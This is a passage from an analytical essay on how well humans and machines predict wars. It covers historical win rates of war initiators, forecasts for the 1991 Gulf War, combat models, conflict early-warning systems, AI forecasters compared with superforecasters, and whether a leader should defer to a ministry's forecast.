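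Some of the error may come from the reports' wording rather than the analysts' judgement. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, people who had read the same report gave probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart. In 1961 American military planners put the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba's chance of success at 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the general who wrote the report expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging.

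### Overconfidence and the record of states that attack

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether overconfidence makes people more willing to fight. About 200 volunteers played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds, and they could negotiate, build up their forces or attack. Before playing, each volunteer predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they expected to finish well above the middle, which is impossible for a whole group. The players who launched unprovoked attacks had predicted higher ranks for themselves than the others had. The players who expected to do best also tended to get worse results.

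The volunteers had no armies or voters to answer to. The experiment also could not show that confidence caused the attacks, since competitive people might be both more confident and more likely to attack. Confidence may also have advantages that a short game doesn't capture. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a later paper, used a computer simulation of competing states and found conditions in which overconfident states did better than accurate ones.

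How often states win the wars they start is a rougher test of their leaders' predictions. Lindley and Schildkraut measured this in *Is War Rational?*, using 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They averaged the outcomes recorded in two databases.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
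| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

A large advantage in power helped less than might be expected. States at least three times as powerful as their targets won 62% of the wars they started over the whole period, but only 42% of those since 1945. A leader who compares only the two armies also leaves out outside help for the defender, which made a large difference. Initiators won only two of the nine wars in which other states later joined the defending side.

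These figures depend on which state is counted as starting each war, which is often disputed. The two databases list different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars, and one has Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because Poland took the first militarised action. Other ways of choosing the initiator give overall win rates from 46% to 62%, but the rate falls after 1900 whichever way is used. In an earlier count by Wang and Ray, which covered only wars involving great powers, initiators won 67% of the time in the twentieth century.

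Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they treat each defeat as a sign of miscalculation. This overcounts miscalculations, because leaders who rightly fight at low odds to avoid something worse will lose most of their wars even if their forecasts are perfect. Lindley and Schildkraut acknowledge that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, may have attacked Israel in 1973 expecting to lose militarily but hoping to gain from the diplomacy afterward. Japan's leaders in 1941 also went to war without expecting to defeat the United States.

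The win rate is more useful as a starting point for a forecast. If the leader in the example takes wars since 1945 as the reference class and counts a draw as a failure, as the leader's own definition does, the chance of victory starts at about one in three. That is much closer to the machine's 20% than to the leader's 70%. However, 23 wars is a small sample that ends in 1991, and the leader may have good reasons to think this war is different, but should be able to say what they are.

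### Three wars and what people expected

Officials and scholars made an unusual number of specific predictions in the months before the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects many of them. The institute continues the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who forecast wars by comparing them statistically with past battles. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) gives Dupuy's figures and the army's. The table compares the predictions with the American losses listed by the US Department of Defense.

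| Forecaster | US killed and wounded | US killed | Length of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army planners | Up to 20,000 in five days | Not given | Six months |
| Central Command medical staff | 20,000 | 7,000 | Not given |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 | 15–21 days on the ground |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the better case | About 20 days on the ground |
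| Trevor Dupuy | 3,337 | Not given | 42 days |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Not given | Under 1,000 | A week or less |
| **Result** | **614** | **147** | **38 days of bombing, then 100 hours on the ground** |

Before the 1991 Gulf War, army planners expected more than thirty times as many casualties in the first five days of fighting as American forces suffered in the whole war. Outside scholars also guessed too high, although Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that they were generally closer than the Pentagon. Dupuy's forecast, which Anderson presents as evidence that the army should use historical statistics, was still more than five times too high. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) concedes that actual casualties fell below even the forecast's widest margin of error. Dupuy's figure of 42 days matches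 the total length of the war, but according to the institute, none of these forecasters foresaw the long air campaign that took up most of it.

Mearsheimer came closest without using a model, by judging that the coalition's troops were far better than Iraq's. This is weak evidence that judgement beats calculation, because when many people make predictions, someone will be close by luck. He also expected the coalition to break through the strongest Iraqi defences, but it largely went around them.

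The first official estimates may have been less wrong than they seem, because they probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps. Partly because of the casualties this might cause, the government approved a larger force and a flanking attack. Since the original plan was never carried out, the outcome doesn't show whether the estimates for it were wrong. This doesn't excuse the army's estimate of 20,000 casualties in five days, which it was still using in mid-February, long after the plan had changed.

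None of these forecasters predicted that the United States would lose, but overestimating the cost of a war can stop it as effectively as overestimating the chance of defeat. In the example, if the general staff put the cost of fighting at 50 when it was really 20, the leader would settle even though the true chance of victory was 70% and attacking was the better choice. In January 1991 the US Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47.

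American officials escalated the war in Vietnam despite a warning that proved justified. In April and September 1964, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two war games at the Pentagon, part of a series known as Sigma, to test whether gradually heavier bombing of North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In both games, the players representing the North kept up their support, and the American side had to commit more forces without getting closer to victory. The September game suggested that destroying all 94 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list would not prevent the North from sending more help. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, was among the players.

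Sustained bombing began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years. The number of American troops in South Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, and the North won in 1975. The games were right about the bombing, but they produced a story about how the war might go, without a probability. A doubter could fairly say that the story depended on how a few Americans imagined the decisions of leaders in Hanoi. People also remember a game that foresaw a disaster more easily than the games that were wrong.

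The Afghan government fell sooner than almost anyone had predicted. In June 2021 American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated that it could collapse six to twelve months after US troops left. The troops were due to leave by 31 August, which put the likely collapse between February and August 2022. On 8 July Joe Biden called a complete Taliban takeover "highly unlikely", citing the government's 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban fighters. By 11 August, with provincial capitals falling, officials were telling reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days. The Taliban entered the city four days later.

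The August forecast was literally correct, since four days is within 90 days. A forecaster who had given a 90% chance of Kabul falling by early November would have earned an excellent Brier score. But that forecast would not have helped people planning an evacuation, who needed to know the chance that the city would fall within a week.

The planners in 1990 and the officials in 2021 may have made much the same mistake. They could count an army's soldiers and weapons, but they couldn't tell how many of the soldiers would fight. "The Iraqis didn't resist," Epstein told the Los Angeles Times (1991) after the war. Counting equipment makes leaders too pessimistic when an enemy's army doesn't fight, and too optimistic when an ally's doesn't. In 2022 many experts instead underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight and expected Kyiv to fall within days. A leader who receives a forecast of an 80%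 chance of defeat should therefore ask what it assumes about the neighbour's garrison, and how the number would change if half the garrison went home.

### Disputes that never become wars

The record of past wars makes forecasters look worse than they are, because it leaves out many of the easiest cases. Researchers call this a selection effect. If two governments can both see that one of them would win quickly, the weaker one has a strong reason to give way. In March 1939, Germany occupied the Czech lands after their president, Emil Hácha, had ordered the army not to resist. No list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths includes that occupation, although it would have been easy to predict who would win if the Czechs had fought.

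Suppose that in each of 100 disputes, one state demands territory from another. In 60 of them, both governments know that the state making the demand would have a 90% chance of winning a war. The weaker state gives way in 50 of these and fights in 10. In the other 40 disputes the odds are even, and all of them end in war. The states making demands should then win about 29 of the 50 wars, or 58%, compared with about 74% if all 100 disputes had led to war. A forecaster who knew the exact odds in every dispute would expect a Brier score of 0.15 if all 100 were fought, but a worse score of 0.22 on the 50 wars that take place.

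Superior power may be such a poor guide to who wins wars partly because powerful states often get what they want with a threat, so the wars they do fight include more of the doubtful cases. The low win rate of states that start wars also doesn't show that demanding territory seldom works, because it leaves out demands that were met without a war.

A different kind of selection affects the leaders who attack. Imagine 100 leaders who each have a 50% chance of winning. Half of them estimate it at 70% and half at 30%, so as a group they have no bias. If a settlement worth 30 is available, only the leaders who estimate 70% will attack, and about half of them will lose. Anyone who studied only the resulting wars would correctly find that the leaders who fought were overconfident, but would wrongly conclude that leaders in general are. The leader with the disputed province, who estimates 70% and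 is about to attack, therefore has more reason to suspect an error than a leader who has decided to settle.

Some one-sided disputes still end in war. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991 despite facing a much stronger coalition, and leaders who expect to lose office if they back down may fight whatever the odds. Researchers also can't easily correct for the disputes that were settled without war. They can score a forecast of what happens "if we attack in May" only if the attack takes place. If the leader settles, nobody will know whether a forecast of 70% or one of 20% was closer to the truth.

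## How well machines predict wars

The ministry's 20% is a prediction about who will win, and machines have less of a track record on that than on other questions about war. Governments mostly use conflict-forecasting software to estimate whether violence will break out somewhere, or how many people will die in a conflict that has already begun. A program could do both well and still not help the leader, for example by correctly forecasting that fighting over the province would kill 3,000 people a month without predicting which army would hold it in December.

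### Combat models

The first attempts to calculate who would win dealt with single battles. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester reasoned that in modern combat every soldier can fire at any enemy in range, so each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two armies, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action, then:

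dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers. If the armies are equally effective, 1,000 soldiers would wipe out 700 and have about 714 left. An army outnumbered two to one would need soldiers four times as effective to fight to a draw. For hand-to-hand fighting, where soldiers can't all fight at once, Lanchester used the number of soldiers instead of its square.

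These equations predict only a winner. To get a probability, an analyst has to estimate how uncertain the effectiveness figures are. Suppose the leader has 50,000 troops and the garrison in the province has 40,000. The attack succeeds if the leader's soldiers are at least 64% as effective as the defenders, since (40/50)² = 0.64. Troops attacking prepared positions may well fall short of that. If the analyst thinks they have only a 20% chance of reaching it, the forecast is a 20% chance of victory. If half the garrison went home, the attackers would need to be only 16% as effective, and they would probably win. Nearly all of the forecast therefore depends on a judgement about training, terrain and morale, which the equations can't supply. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that Lanchester's equations could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima, but he worked out the effectiveness figures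 from the battle itself.

Trevor Dupuy, one of the forecasters of the 1991 Gulf War, tried to use historical data to measure these missing factors. His model gives each weapon a lethality score, based on features such as its range, accuracy and rate of fire, and adds up the scores for each side. It then multiplies each total by factors for terrain, weather and whether the side is attacking or defending, and by a combat effectiveness value for the quality of the troops. The model predicts that the side with the larger result will win.

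Dupuy estimated combat effectiveness by comparing the results of battles with what the rest of his model predicted. He concluded that German troops in the Second World War were about 20% more effective than the British and Americans they fought. But this method attributes to the soldiers everything that the other factors miss. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that the value includes logistics, so the Germans, who were often short of supplies, may have been even better soldiers than the figure suggests. The records behind the model are also incomplete and inconsistent, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018), and analysts have to fill the gaps with military judgement. A garrison that hasn't fought for twenty years has no recent battles from which to calculate its effectiveness.

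Simpler rules for predicting casualties from the ratio of forces disagree with each other. The Dupuy Institute quotes a 1958 US Army manual that assessed casualties in inverse ratio to combat power, so an advancing force with a five-to-one advantage would lose a fifth as many soldiers as the enemy. Another rule, in the version that the research organisation RAND described in 1992, holds that an attacker with three times as many troops as a well-prepared defender loses the same share of its force as the defender does. If we measure combat power in troops, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage suffers a third of the defender's losses under the army's rule and three times the defender's losses under the other, a ninefold difference.

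### National power and who wins disputes

Political scientists usually start from national statistics instead of battles. The standard index of a country's power, as *The Balance of Power and War* explains, combines its share of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The capability ratio is one country's share of two countries' combined score, so a country with 6% of the world's capabilities facing one with 2% has a ratio of 75%.

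In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They then applied machine learning to the figures behind the ratio, replacing its fixed formula with a combination of algorithms that learned from past disputes how those figures related to the results. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives the probability that each side would win. It predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio did.

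That is a large improvement on a very poor measure, but it may still leave most outcomes unexplained. Most militarised disputes involve only threats, shows of force or minor clashes and never become wars. A state can "win" one because its opponent withdraws a patrol boat, which is weak evidence of whether it could hold a province against an army for seven months. Selection probably explains part of the ratio's failure in disputes too, as it does in wars.

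Even so, Carroll and Kenkel's result gives a minister reason to ask how the ministry's system arrived at the 20%. If it mainly applies a fixed formula to the two countries' populations, factories and defence budgets, its method barely predicts who wins. If it learned from past disputes, the minister should ask how many of them were wars.

### Where violence will break out

Forecasters have made more progress in predicting violence than in predicting who will win. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflict by country and by map square, with each square about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), Havard Hegre leads VIEWS at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and the UN Development Programme and the European Union's diplomatic service use it. ACLED, a non-profit, pays about 150 researchers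 around the world to record riots, crackdowns and attacks. Its model, CAST, uses these records to forecast organised political violence up to six months ahead, and its users include UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry.

Both models rely heavily on data about recent violence. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. CAST correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal gangs had been fighting, would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. But a model that forecasts conflict in many places every month will get some of them exactly right by luck.

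*The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a less successful forecast, for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 had that many. ShapeFinder, the paper's new model, predicted 8 such squares. The example shows how a forecast can go wrong by staying close to the recent past, but it doesn't show how VIEWS performs in general, because people presenting a new model tend to choose examples that suit it.

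Predicting that the near future will resemble the recent past works reasonably well during a war, because a country at war this month will probably be at war next month, but it works badly for predicting the start of a war. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) points out that severe tension can last a long time before it turns into violence. The best single forecast for a peaceful country is therefore usually close to zero deaths, which will nearly always be right but gives no warning of a war.

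The organisers therefore asked research teams for a probability for each possible number of deaths. A team could give, for example, a 97% chance of none and a 1% chance of more than a thousand. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one team's entry, says that the teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by the end of June 2024. This kept them from adjusting their models to fit the outcomes.

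Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only once fighting has begun. All of the models seemed unreliable to him for predicting new conflicts. He argued that the data often leave out what sets off a crisis. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it. Disinformation also makes social media a less reliable source of data.

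Because new wars are rare, even a system that predicts most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a war begins in 1% of the country-years that a system monitors, and the system raises an alarm before 80% of these wars but also in 5% of the peaceful years. In 1,000 country-years, it would predict 8 of the 10 wars and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. A government that mobilised its army after every alarm would usually be responding to a false one, and the mobilisation might frighten its neighbours.

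This is why successful warnings are hard to judge by themselves. Anshu Roy, founder of the American company Rhombus Power, says that its Guardian system warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), Roy says it detected unusual activity at strategic locations, in data as detailed as business transactions near Russian bases. If his account is accurate, the system did something useful. But Roy sells it, and a buyer would also need to know how often it had warned of invasions that never came.

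Differences in national power don't seem to help much in predicting wars either. In an analysis of pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, *The Balance of Power and War* found that the stronger country was more likely to start a confrontation, but also that unequal pairs were less likely to have one. It treats these results as contradictory, although both could be true if confrontations between unequal countries are rare and the stronger country usually starts them. The effect of power differences on the chance of conflict was negligible in any case.

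RAND completed a newer system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, in February 2026. During a truce between the United States and Iran that spring, The Economist asked RAND for the system's estimate of the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. It was 20%, higher than many experts would have given. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the inputs or the output, which RAND normally does for a government agency. In late November, Khamenei's son was leading Iran and its forces were still fighting. If the regime survives until January, a forecaster who gave a 5% chance will have scored better than the system. But one forecast isn't enough to judge whether Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, is right to call the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have wanted.

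SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) proposes a platform that would run a model of geopolitical risks thousands of times to find ways conflict might break out. If 800 of 1,000 simulated crises end in war, the platform could report an 80% chance of war. But repeating the simulation only shows more precisely what its assumptions imply. If the designers have overestimated how readily a government will back down, every run will contain the same mistake.

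*Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* recommends using conflict models mainly to help analysts think and to identify unexpected conflicts. Current models are well suited to helping analysts think, but identifying unexpected conflicts is the task on which users trust them least.

### Language models and the best human forecasters

A ministry that builds a forecasting system today would probably base it on large language models. The best evidence on these models' accuracy comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose geopolitical forecasts have ranked among the most accurate in long tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

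ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's counts of violent events. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to examine their reasoning before giving a final forecast.

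The institute qualified its finding. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. For Cassi's system, a test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not establish it. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison once enough of the questions have been settled.

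Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, reported superforecasters' concerns that too many of the test's questions rewarded access to data, and that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Forecasters in the same survey noted that AI did well when numbers were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical questions on which data were sparse, a category that includes a planned attack on a neighbour.

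A more technical criticism concerns the information that ForecastBench supplies. For each market question, the forecasters see a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined how much they added to it. Converted to Brier scores adjusted for difficulty, the results on market questions were roughly:

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
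| Cassi's system | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.060 |
| Someone who copied the price shown | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 0.10 |
| The same models, without the price | 0.235 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |

Of the 527 forecasters and systems that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the market without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to omit the correction for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

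Without the market price, the test models barely did better than answering 50% every time. Most of them are simpler than Cassi's system, and a defence ministry would build something better. But a ministry planning a secret attack would have no public market price for its chances of success. A market on who will hold the province in December would not help much, since its price would mostly reflect doubts about whether anyone would attack. Before relying on the 20% forecast, the leader should find out how well the ministry's system performs without a market price or expert consensus.

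Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a separate comparison since 2024. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of leading bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same 99 questions, all resolved by May. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they scored −20.03. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest.

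The individual results favoured the humans more, with nine of the ten professionals finishing ahead of every bot, although luck can easily change the order of individuals over 99 questions. Combining two to ten strong bots gave better forecasts than the best bot alone, but adding dozens of weaker ones made the forecasts worse. If a government's agencies each have their own system, an average of all of them could therefore be less accurate than an average of the best few.

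Both comparisons make it plausible that a good AI system now forecasts world events about as well as the best humans. They also suggest that it would do much better than the officials in Friedman's surveys, who scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%. But the questions in these comparisons range from elections to car sales. Metaculus gives two typical examples: how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March. Even perfect scores on such questions would not directly show that a system could predict who will win a war.

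### How many wars a test would need

The direct way to measure how well a system predicts wars would be to score its predictions on many of them. Suppose a ministry's system predicts whether the attacker will achieve its aim, and the ministry wants to know if it is right 80% of the time or only 60%. After five wars, a system that is right 60% of the time has a one in three chance of getting at least four right, which would make it look like an 80% forecaster.

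A reasonable test should have no more than a 5% chance of passing a 60% forecaster, and an 80% chance of passing an 80% forecaster. The standard formula for the number of wars needed is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 32.6

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Rounding up, the ministry needs 33 independent wars, and the system must be right about at least 25 of them. A 60% forecaster would do that about 4% of the time. The number of wars depends heavily on how good the alternative is:

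| Accuracy of the weaker forecaster | Wars needed to identify an 80% forecaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 70% | 119 |

Wars are far too rare to test each new forecasting system on 33 of them. The list that Lindley and Schildkraut used includes 23 wars between states from 1946 to 1991, or about one every two years. At that rate, 33 wars would take 66 years, and a ministry replaces its software far more often than that. Comparing two systems on the same wars and scoring their exact probabilities would make better use of each case, but it wouldn't shorten the test from decades to months.

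The wars would also have to be independent, and many aren't. A system that overrates Russian equipment could be wrong about every war in which one side uses it. If the 33 wars came in groups of three, and the errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent wars.

Testing the system on past wars avoids waiting for new ones to end, but a language model's training text includes accounts of how the Gulf War and the Vietnam War ended, so a model that answers correctly may only be repeating what it was trained on. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the war began. Civil wars and individual battles would provide more cases, but a system that predicts who will win a battle may not be able to predict whether the victor can hold the ground for seven months, or whether an ally will join the other side.

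### From short questions to whole wars

Nobody can test these systems on enough wars, so a leader has to decide how far their skill on other questions carries over. Some of it probably does, because good forecasters look for similar past cases, update when the facts change and avoid extreme probabilities without strong evidence. These habits should help in forecasting wars as well as elections. A machine that starts from how attacking states have fared in the past would at least not ignore that record, as a confident general might.

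The main reason for doubt is that wars differ from the test questions. The Metaculus questions were settled within about five months, while an attack in May has to produce a result that lasts until the end of December. Metaculus also instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most questions, but an invasion upsets the status quo, and a bot that favours it might overestimate the chance that the neighbour gets the province back or that the front line stays where it is.

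War is also harder to forecast than a car company's deliveries because the opponent adapts. The neighbour will move troops to wherever the attack seems likely to succeed. Much of the important information is secret, including the neighbour's plans and the condition of its ammunition. The ministry's system may have better information about the leader's own army than any public benchmark provides, which could make the system more accurate than its public scores suggest, or could make it more confident without making it more accurate.

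One way to use skill on short questions is to divide a war into smaller predictions. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method for doing this. Analysts develop scenarios, break each one down into its causes and early signs, and turn the signs into questions with clear answers. Human forecasters then give probabilities, and the analysts reconsider the scenario if the results are surprising. The method, which shares its name with RAND's AI system, came out of RAND's crowd-forecasting programme, which has since closed. The programme's archive contains more than 200,000 forecasts but only 298 scored questions, so even a large project builds a track record slowly.

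For the province, the questions might be whether the two bridges will still carry fuel in June, whether the garrison will be cut off by August, whether other states will stay out, and whether the army can survive a counterattack in the autumn. If the leader needs all four to go well, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have, the chance of victory is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Forecasters could check the first answer in June, long before the war is decided.

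Small errors compound in such a chain. If the true chance at each of the four steps is 70% instead of 80%, the chance of victory is 24% instead of 41%. A forecaster who is ten percentage points too optimistic on each question would still get a respectable score in a tournament, but would make the attack seem much more promising than it is. The chain can also leave out a step, such as a revolt at home, or include one that victory doesn't require, and these mistakes wouldn't show up in scores on the four questions.

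### Choosing targets in Iran

Military AI has improved fastest at helping forces find and strike targets, which doesn't require forecasting who will win. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised an "AI-first" strategy. When the war with Iran began the next month, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which uses Palantir technology to combine intelligence and help commanders select and strike targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes the war as showing how AI can shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

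Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The campaign was nearly complete by that measure, but *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) reports that the United States had achieved none of Donald Trump's stated goals by June. In November, Iran was still attacking oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

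Choosing targets is a different task from predicting who will win, so this is not evidence that machines are bad at predicting winners. But forecasters did not need advanced software to find a warning in past wars. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) sees Iran as another failure of strategic air power, and the Pentagon's 1964 war games had already raised doubts about whether bombing North Vietnam would work. A forecaster could have started from how often bombing alone had achieved aims like Trump's.

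The targeting also went wrong. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk was that nobody would check the machine's answers afterwards.

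## How much weight a leader should give the machine's number

A leader can't wait for 33 wars to find out how good the ministry's system is, and must decide now whether its 20% should replace their own 70%. The argument for simply adopting the 20% has four premises:

1. The system is more accurate than the leader on cases like this one.
2. The leader has motives to disbelieve it.
3. The leader knows nothing relevant that the system lacks.
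4. Past overrides of such forecasts have not improved the results.

If all four are true, the leader has no good reason to keep any part of the 70%. But a leader facing defeat may be able to challenge some of them.

### Accuracy and motives

AI systems' success at forecasting other world events doesn't settle the first premise, which is about wars. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise extra scrutiny of any military system that predicts human behaviour rather than something governed by physics, such as a missile's path. They add that some uncertainty can't be eliminated, just as no amount of data about a fair coin will reveal the next toss. They therefore conclude that commanders must still use their own judgement.

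However, the leader can't predict the next toss either. Irreducible uncertainty explains why the forecast is 20% instead of zero, but it doesn't make 70% any more likely to be right. The premise only requires the system to be better than this leader. If the leader's 70% is a gut feeling, the system probably is better, given how badly the officials in Friedman's surveys did. If the 70% comes from six months of work by a good general staff, the system's advantage is unproven.

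The leader's motives are easier to establish. The leader may have promised victory, and may lose office by settling. These motives make the 70% less informative, though not necessarily false. A leader who would say 70% before any war gives the cabinet no information about this one. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He took this to mean what he hoped, that Persia would fall, but the forecast came true when he lost his own empire. A leader who has inherited an unpopular war may instead welcome a forecast of defeat, and should then be suspicious of how readily they believe it.

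In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander described rejecting an unwelcome forecast. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently committed its money and energy to getting such a treaty. He decided the question was outside the range of things these systems predict well, and did not give up hope. He admitted that this looked bad, because he was writing about how other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, and had rejected them himself the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his own views.

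Alexander's reason may be good, since these systems have a track record mainly on short, simple questions, and he notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But he raised the objection only after seeing the numbers, and it would have applied equally to an encouraging forecast of 40%. A leader can avoid this problem by writing down, before the system produces a forecast, which kinds of question they trust it on. Alexander also didn't need to dispute the number. If the treaty is valuable enough, a 1% chance of getting it could justify the effort, just as a country threatened with a murderous occupation may be right to fight with a 20% chance of winning.

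### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a private fact that should override a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula that uses a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the 90% estimate, because a broken leg is decisive but too rare for the formula to include.

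Leaders sometimes have facts like this. In 1942 a comparison of fleets would have favoured Japan in the central Pacific, but American codebreakers had learned that the Japanese planned to attack a place they called "AF", which the codebreakers suspected was Midway. To check, they had the garrison there report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. American carriers were waiting when the attack came, and their aircraft destroyed all four Japanese carriers.

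A leader can test whether a private fact is strong enough to change the decision. Attacking becomes as good as the settlement when the chance of success reaches 50%. Raising that chance from 20% to 50% moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so the fact must be at least four times as likely if the attack would succeed as if it would fail. To justify the full 70%, it must be more than nine times as likely.

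Suppose the commander of the garrison has secretly offered to change sides. The leader would expect such an offer in 60% of cases where the attack would succeed, but also in 30% of cases where it would fail, because the offer may be a trap or the commander's troops may refuse to follow. The offer is only twice as likely if the attack would succeed as if it would fail, so it raises the chance of victory from 20% to 33%, and at 33% the leader should still settle.

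A leader can also easily imagine a broken leg where there is none. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more predictions than they correct. When trainees predicted Japan's defeat, Tojo reportedly replied that unforeseen events decide wars. His reply cited no private fact, and unforeseen events could equally have helped the Americans. Advisers could ask whether the leader would have mentioned the commander's offer if the forecast had been 80%.

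Unlike Meehl's formula, a language model can take a broken leg into account if that fact is included in its input. The ministry can add the commander's offer to the system's information and run the forecast again. If the forecast rises only to 25%, the leader gives the offer more weight than the system does, and an intelligence officer who knows the commander may be able to help judge how much it matters. That officer, rather than the leader's office, should also write the description of the offer, since the wording could affect the result. If the offer is too sensitive to enter, the leader has information that the system lacks and may adjust the forecast by as much as that information supports.

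### What happens when people overrule formulas

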